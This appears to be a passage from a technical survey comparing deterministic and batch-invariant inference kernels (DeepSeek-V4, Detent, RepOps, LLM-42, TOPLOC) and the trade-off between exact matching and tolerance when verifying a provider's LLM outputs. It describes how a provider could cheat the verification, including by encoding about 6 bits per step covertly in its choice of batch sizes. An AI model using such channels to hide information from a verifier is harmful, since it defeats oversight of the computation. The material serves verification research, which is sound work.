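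The model in *DeepSeek-V4* mixes bfloat16, FP8 and 4-bit arithmetic. The paper describes two attention kernels that add in the same order. One keeps each sequence on a single processor of the GPU, and the other spreads a sequence across several processors when there are too few sequences to fill the chip. For the backward pass, DeepSeek replaced atomic additions with a separate buffer for each processor and a final sum in a fixed order. DeepSeek calls the overhead "minimal" but gives no figures.

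*Detent* keeps the engines' fast kernels and fixes only the few values through which the batch affects the choice of kernel. Zhao and colleagues also keep the standard kernels, but they process each prompt alone and then pad every generation step to the same batch size. A padded step took 32.6 milliseconds, compared with 19.4 for standard kernels alone and 88.4 for batch-invariant ones.

| Method | Formats | What can change without changing the bits | Cost compared with ordinary kernels |
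|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | bfloat16 | Batch | 1.6 times the serving time |
| Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, measured by Xin and colleagues | bfloat16 | Batch | 1.67 to 10.3 times the time per token |
| *Detent* | bfloat16 | Batch | 1.04 to 1.17 times the time per token |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | bfloat16, FP8, 4-bit | Batch | No figures |
| RepOps, in *Verde* | FP32 | Type of GPU | 1.6 to 3.2 times the inference time |

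The largest slowdowns for the deterministic modes come from overloaded servers with growing queues. When Xin and colleagues kept each server within its own capacity, the two cases they checked still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as *Detent*.

Among these methods, only RepOps is designed to produce the same bits on different types of GPU. According to *Verde*, RepOps adds the products within each dot product one after another, in a fixed order, and runs the dot products in parallel. It needs standard arithmetic on every chip, which NVIDIA GPUs generally provide in FP32 but less often in FP16. The first version ran on only one GPU at a time. On an A100, it took 58% longer than ordinary FP32 inference for Llama-3.1-1B and 98% longer for the 8-billion-parameter model. Since FP32 takes about twice as long as bfloat16, RepOps would take roughly three to four times as long as ordinary bfloat16 inference.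 Gensyn's later INT8 and bfloat16 versions were also several times slower than PyTorch in training.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that batch-invariant kernels slow down every request, even if only a few need reproducible answers. Their system generates tokens with ordinary kernels, recomputes the tokens of selected requests in a fixed way, and discards any that differ. With it, a provider could sell exact answers only to customers who want to check them, but it could then cheat the others without risk of being caught.

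Batch-invariant kernels also have a drawback for a verifier who wants to know what else the provider's chips were computing. Their output doesn't depend on the batch size, so the verifier can't use it to detect extra sequences in the batch. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels that do depend on the batch, so that the verifier could infer its size from the rounding errors.

### Exact matching or a tolerance

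Exact matching gives a cheater almost no freedom to alter the numbers, because each stored value has only one acceptable result. Badash and colleagues criticise the usual argument for allowing a tolerance, that honest differences are "small enough" to ignore, because nobody has shown that it holds against a provider who chooses the errors deliberately.

The provider still controls some of the recorded settings. If it can choose any batch size from 1 to 64 at each step, it can encode 6 bits per step in the list of batch sizes, or 750 bytes over a 1,000-token answer. A declared batching rule or batch-invariant kernels would remove most of this freedom.

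A check that allows a tolerance requires much less disclosure than an exact one. Cankaya's approach depends on the provider revealing its chips, library versions, kernels and batch sizes. A treaty between states could require this, but most customers of a commercial service could not. TOPLOC needs only a short proof from the provider and a single fast pass by the verifier, whereas an exact check on a matching GPU has to repeat the generation token by token.

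Exact matching can also break when the provider updates its software. Moving from version 11.8 of NVIDIA's CUDA to 12.1 changed the hidden states in Cankaya's tests by 1% to 5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing. The verifier has to keep every version the provider has used, and an emulator needs a new kernel catalogue after any update that affects kernel choice.

An honest provider can also fail the check because of a mistake in its records, for example if a software bug logs a batch of 17 sequences as 16. The size of the mismatch would not show whether the cause was a bug or fraud, since an honest change of library on an L40 altered 37% of the values in the first multiplication. A tolerance wide enough to allow for a different chip would accept the same run, because changing the batch size affects the results no more than changing the chip does.
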